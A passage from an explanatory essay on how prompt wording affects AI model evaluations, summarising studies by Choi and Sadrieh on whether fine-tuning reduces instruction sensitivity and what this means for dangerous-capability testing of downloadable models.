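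Choi (2026) has since tested it on search results in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*. The models had to judge whether a passage answers a query. Choi trained each model on 10,000 examples that all used the same instruction, then tested it with ten other wordings. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores across those ten wordings, where 100 is a perfect ranking of the passages.

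| Model | Before training | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The reply to Apollo holds up well for the two smaller models, because fine-tuning removed 54% to 71% of their spread. The largest model varied little to begin with, and neither of its changes is clearly different from zero. But the difference between its two training instructions is statistically reliable, so the choice of instruction affected how sensitive the model was afterwards. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar but less certain pattern, and Mistral-7B did not.

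Averaged over all ten test wordings, models trained with the short instruction also scored between 1.1 and 2.3 points higher than those trained with the detailed one. Two teams that fine-tune the same model with different instructions could therefore reach different verdicts, however many wordings they tested.

Whether fine-tuning helped could depend on how answers were scored. In a second test, on product searches, Qwen3-8B was somewhat more sensitive to wording after fine-tuning when Choi scored its written answers. The increase disappeared when Choi instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers. Formatting errors don't explain the difference, because more than 99% of the written answers were valid.

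Evaluators could train the model on many wordings at once. Sadrieh found that this improved accuracy but did not reliably steady the answers to individual questions. Different wordings pulled 57% of the model's trainable parameters in conflicting directions, and averaging across wordings cancelled out about a fifth of the training signal. Two methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variance on individual questions when Sadrieh trained all of a model's parameters. Evaluators who do this have to choose the wordings, the training method and the data as well as the test.

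Neither Choi nor Sadrieh used a dangerous-capability evaluation, and suitable training data for such evaluations are scarce. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, whereas Choi used 10,000 training examples. Training on hazardous material could also teach the model something new, and the score would then overstate what the model knew before training.

Fine-tuning belongs in the evaluation of models that anyone can download, such as Meta's, because attackers can fine-tune them too. If a company offers a model only through an interface that doesn't allow training, testing a fine-tuned version measures a system that outsiders can't use unless they steal the model. The results outsiders get will still depend on how they word their requests.
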